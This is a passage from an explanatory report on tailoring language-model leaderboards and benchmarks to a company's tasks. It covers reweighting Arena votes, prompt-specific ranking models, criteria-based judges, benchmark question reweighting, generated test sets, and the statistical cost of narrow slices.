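The researchers also found that, on political and historical disputes, answers that took a side won 54% of 81 decisive battles against answers that presented several views. This preference was not significant, but with 81 votes they could reliably have detected only a preference of about 68% or more.

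### The interface and its ten users

Jung and colleagues built an interface that shows a tree of prompt categories beside a ranking of models. Users can include or exclude any branch of the tree, give some categories more weight, and open a category to read its prompts. The ranking updates immediately and shows each model's win rate in every chosen category.

Ten people tried the prototype, all with experience of developing or evaluating AI models. In a 45-minute video call, each chose one of ten models for a task from their own work or a task the researchers supplied, such as tutoring, and explained their thinking aloud. They received about $35 each.

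Participants often found that a broad category included prompts they didn't need. One was choosing a model to teach mathematics and removed the advanced topics. Another had expected Claude Opus to do best, but found that Gemini Pro ranked higher on the categories they had chosen. Some participants also noticed small samples. One dismissed a model's 100% win rate because it came from so few votes, and another added related categories to get more data. People with less experience might not be so careful.

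Experienced people could use the interface, and several found it more relevant than an ordinary leaderboard. The study had no comparison group, and nobody tested the chosen models on the participants' tasks.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose the insurance company is comparing two models and finds 1,000 decisive public votes between them.

| Kind of prompt | Votes | Prefer model A | Share of public votes | Company's weight |
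|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 600 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Questions about documents | 300 | 48% | 30% | 30% |
| Business letters | 100 | 42% | 10% | 70% |

With the public weights, A wins 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 48 + 0.1 × 42 = 54.6% of the time. With the company's weights, A wins 0.3 × 48 + 0.7 × 42 = 43.8% of the time, so B comes first.

The second result is much less precise, because it depends mostly on 100 votes about letters. If each kind of prompt i has weight wᵢ and nᵢ votes, the weighted result is about as precise as

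n = 1 / Σ(wᵢ² / nᵢ)

equally weighted votes. Here that is 1 / (0.3²/300 + 0.7²/100), or 192. The 95% confidence interval for A's share runs from about 37% to 51%, so the models could still be equally good. By the usual sample-size formula, the company would need about 680 equally weighted votes to detect B's lead reliably.

### Predicting the ranking for a prompt

Rare tasks make this problem worse. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts concerned SQL, a language for querying databases. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that a stable SQL ranking would take 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts. At 0.6% of prompts, that means 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total. Three members of the team co-founded Arena.

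To solve this, they trained a language model to predict the ranking for any prompt. They started with small models of up to 7 billion parameters and replaced the layer that produces words with one that produces a score for each of 130 models. These scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula, as on an ordinary leaderboard, but they change with the prompt.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded votes (up to 1.5 million) as probable as possible. The network takes only the prompt as input, so it can rank all 130 models on a new prompt without running any of them. It can also use votes on similar prompts, so votes on other database questions help it rank models for a question about joining database tables.

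Frick and colleagues first tested the predictions on 41,507 votes kept out of the training data. The overall ranking predicted these votes slightly better than a coin toss. The best prompt-specific ranking beat the overall ranking by several times that margin.

They then ran a live test on Arena in January 2025. Software sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted score, and voters compared the answer with another model's. The best of four versions of the software scored 1,389, compared with 1,364 for the strongest single model, so it would win about 53.6% of the points against that model. The 25-point lead is probably too large because it comes from the best of four versions. If the versions were equally good and split the 8,616 votes evenly, picking the highest score would add about eight points by luck. But all four beat the strongest single model, so the predictions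 were useful to Arena's voters.

A company can also submit its past prompts. The software predicts the win rate for each pair of models on every prompt, averages each pair's win rates, and fits one Bradley-Terry ranking to the averages. Suppose it gives model A a 60% chance of beating model B on 70 of the company's 100 prompts and a 30% chance on the other 30. A's average win rate is then 51%, which puts it about seven rating points ahead of B.

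With 100 to 250 prompts, such predictions came close to the rankings from actual votes on mathematics and on Chinese prompts, both of which have many votes in Arena. Predictions for insurance letters would depend on far fewer relevant votes, and the network gives one score per model with no margin of error, so the company could not tell how uncertain the scores are. The network also cannot score a model released after its training until Arena collects new votes and retrains it.

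The software can also use these predictions to keep the average cost per prompt under a set limit, by sending prompts to expensive models only where those models are most likely to help. In a test with seven models, this gave better scores than single models of similar cost.

### Stating preferences in words

Two companies with identical prompts may still want different answers. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets users choose topics and also state criteria, such as "concise responses that are easy to read". A model judge compares answers to 522 prompts from Arena according to those criteria.

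The researchers trained the judge using 10,794 Arena votes on everyday and creative prompts. GPT-4o read each pair of answers and suggested why someone might prefer each one, so each vote gave two training examples with opposite winners. The judge, which has 4 billion parameters, picked the answer that matched the criteria about 97% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1.

The ranking of 12 models changed with the criteria. DeepSeek-R1 came first for detailed analysis and last for concise answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse. About nine in ten pairs of models changed order. This shows that the judge responds to the criteria. Jia and colleagues also treat it as confirmation that the leaderboard adapts to users, but a program that counted words could have reversed much of the ranking too. The criteria came from GPT-4o's guesses about voters' reasons, and the researchers did not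 ask any users whether the rankings matched their preferences.

Stated criteria are most useful when a company knows what it wants and the public votes favour something else, and less useful when people can't describe their preferences accurately. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes asking people to choose between hypothetical systems, such as a fast one with more errors and a slow one with fewer, and calculating the weights from their choices. It sets out the mathematics and leaves the practical tools to later work.

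### Reweighting benchmark questions

An evaluator can reweight the questions in an automatic benchmark instead of reweighting votes. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called BenchAlign. It starts with models that people have already ranked for some purpose, and learns a weight for each question so that the preferred models get higher scores.

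Suppose model A answers the first two of three questions correctly and model B answers only the third, but people prefer B. With equal weights, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 1, A scores 0.4 and B scores 1, which matches the preference. For each pair in which people prefer model i to model j, BenchAlign calculates a penalty from their scores s:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

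In the example, the new weights reduce the penalty from 1.31 to 0.44. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty over all pairs. Evaluators can then test a new model on the same questions without asking anyone to judge its answers.

Gutierrez and colleagues used results from 4,364 models on about 21,000 questions. They took "preferences" from reward models, which predict how people or other models would judge an answer, instead of collecting new human judgements. They applied the reward models to each model's answers on a separate benchmark. The table shows how often each method put two models in the same order as the reward model. The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters.

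| Reward model and quality | Equal weights | Best single task | BenchAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, helpfulness | 54% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT2, helpfulness | 48% | 62% | 62% |
| ArmoRM, honesty | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| DPA, honesty | 57% | 68% | 75% |

Reweighting clearly helped in three of the four cases. In the fourth, choosing the single most relevant task worked just as well. The researchers conclude that the benchmark must already be somewhat related to the preferences.

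BenchAlign could agree with real people less often than it agrees with the reward model. If the reward model ordered 80% of pairs as people would, and its errors were unrelated to BenchAlign's, 78% agreement with the reward model would mean about 67% agreement with people.

The method also needs about 1,000 ranked models and 5,000 questions if the evaluator chooses them without special knowledge. Even with only 100 comparisons per model, ranking 1,000 models would take 50,000 human judgements, or $62,500 at $1.25 each. As few as 20 well-chosen models gave similar results, and ranking them would cost $1,250. But the researchers found those 20 by trying many groups and checking which worked best. They could not find a way to identify them in advance.

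### Tests built from a firm's own documents

A company with no relevant votes can use software to write a test from its documents. *YourBench* (2025) describes a free tool for this from Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The tool splits the documents into passages, and several language models write questions and answers about them, with supporting quotations. Software then removes near-duplicates and questions whose quotations don't match the text. People checked about 2,000 questions and judged around 85% to be clear and answerable from the source.

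As a test, the tool recreated seven subjects from the MMLU knowledge benchmark using Wikipedia pages, for less than $15. Averaged over the subjects, the new questions ranked the models in the same order as the originals. But across individual pairs of model and subject, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38. The correlation may be low partly because the new questions were unusually hard in some subjects, which would not affect the order of the models. However, a company's documents are more like one subject than an average of seven, so the matching ranking is poor evidence that a test built from them would be reliable.

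Marina Danilevsky, a scientist at IBM, made a similar objection when McConnon interviewed her for *AI's new benchmark rule*. She said that success on MMLU subjects does not mean the tool will work on every task. IBM sells AI products and has its own tool for generating tests. Other research is also mixed. *SHELF* (2026) cites one study in which tests based on real documents reproduced the rankings from human-written tests, and another in which model-written questions were valid but easier than the human ones.

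*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence for a company. It studies systems that search a set of documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Two of the three researchers work at Pegasystems, which sells such a system. They had GPT-4o write 100 questions for each of four document collections, then compared the resulting system rankings with those from human questions. Two of the collections came from Pegasystems and together had nearly 200 real user questions.

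The generated questions worked fairly well for ranking four ways of searching the documents, but were unreliable for ranking five language models. On some measures, the two rankings of language models were negatively correlated. Real users asked vaguer questions than GPT-4o did, and van Elburg and colleagues suggest that this affected the choice of model more than the choice of search settings. GPT-4o was also one of the five models, so its questions may have suited it. The models are now old and the comparisons were small, but in this study the method was weaker for comparing models, which is the comparison that matters most to a company choosing one.

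A company should avoid letting a candidate model write its own test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), each model ranked itself first on translation tests that it had written and judged. *Silencer* (2025) found the same kind of bias on mathematics and language tasks. Using several models to write the questions, as YourBench does, should reduce the bias unless the models share a weakness.

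The choice of question writer also affects the quality of a test. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write about 16,700 test questions and removed those that were broken or ambiguous. The share removed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and models that wrote more bad questions tended to produce tests that distinguished less well between other models. Models' skill at answering questions was only moderately related to their skill at writing them.

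These tests suit part of the insurance company's work. It could generate 200 questions about its policies and have an experienced clerk check them. At two minutes per question and $47 an hour, checking would cost about $310. The clerk might reject 30 questions, leaving 170 to test whether each model reads a policy correctly. The company would still need people to compare the letters.

### The cost of a narrower slice

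A problem with all the methods that use votes directly is that fewer votes remain the more closely the prompts match one company's work. The table divides the votes Jung and colleagues analysed, assuming for simplicity that every topic and model appears equally often.

| Prompts included | Votes | Decisive battles per model | Typical chance error in a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 135,634 | 3,711 | 6 points |
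| One of 8 broad headings | 16,954 | 464 | 16 points |
| One of 53 categories | 2,559 | 70 | 41 points |
| One of 400 clusters | 339 | 9 | 114 points |

Arena's top ten models spanned only 26 points in November 2026, so a single category from a dataset this size could not rank them reliably. Rankings for individual voters, such as those Gârbacea and colleagues produced, are even less reliable.

The leaderboard of stated criteria has the same weakness, because it has only six prompts for each of its 87 detailed topics. If a user selects one topic, chance typically moves a model's win rate by about 20 percentage points.

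One remedy is to combine each model's category score with its overall score. Suppose chance typically moves a category score by 41 points, while a model's true strength in a category typically differs from its overall strength by 30 points. The best estimate is then 30² / (30² + 41²), or about 35%, of the way from the overall score to the category score. A model that scores 50 points higher on business letters than overall should keep about 17 of those points. Prompt-to-Leaderboard also shares information between prompts, but its users can't see how much of a prediction comes from relevant votes.

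People who can adjust the weights while watching the ranking could also choose weights that favor a model they already prefer. If two models were equally good at everything and a user tested them on 20 separate categories, there would be a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Someone who preferred the model that came out ahead could then persuade colleagues that the category showing the difference was the important one. Companies can reduce this risk by setting the weights from their own records of what users ask, before they look at the ranking.

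### Whether builders choose better models

None of these studies tested whether builders who used the tool chose a better model for their product than those who used an ordinary leaderboard. The live test of Prompt-to-Leaderboard came closest. Voters preferred the answers from its chosen models, but software rather than a builder chose the model for each prompt, and the voters were visitors to Arena rather than users of a product.

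Copilot Arena, the trial in a code editor, produced a ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's coding ranking than to its overall ranking. This suggests that choosing relevant votes may help, but with at most ten models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Owners of products that already collect votes could run a better test cheaply. They could weight Arena's votes to match the prompts in their product, then check whether the weighted ranking predicted their own users' votes better than the overall ranking did. To get a clear answer, they would need to include many more than ten models and set the weights before looking at their users' votes.
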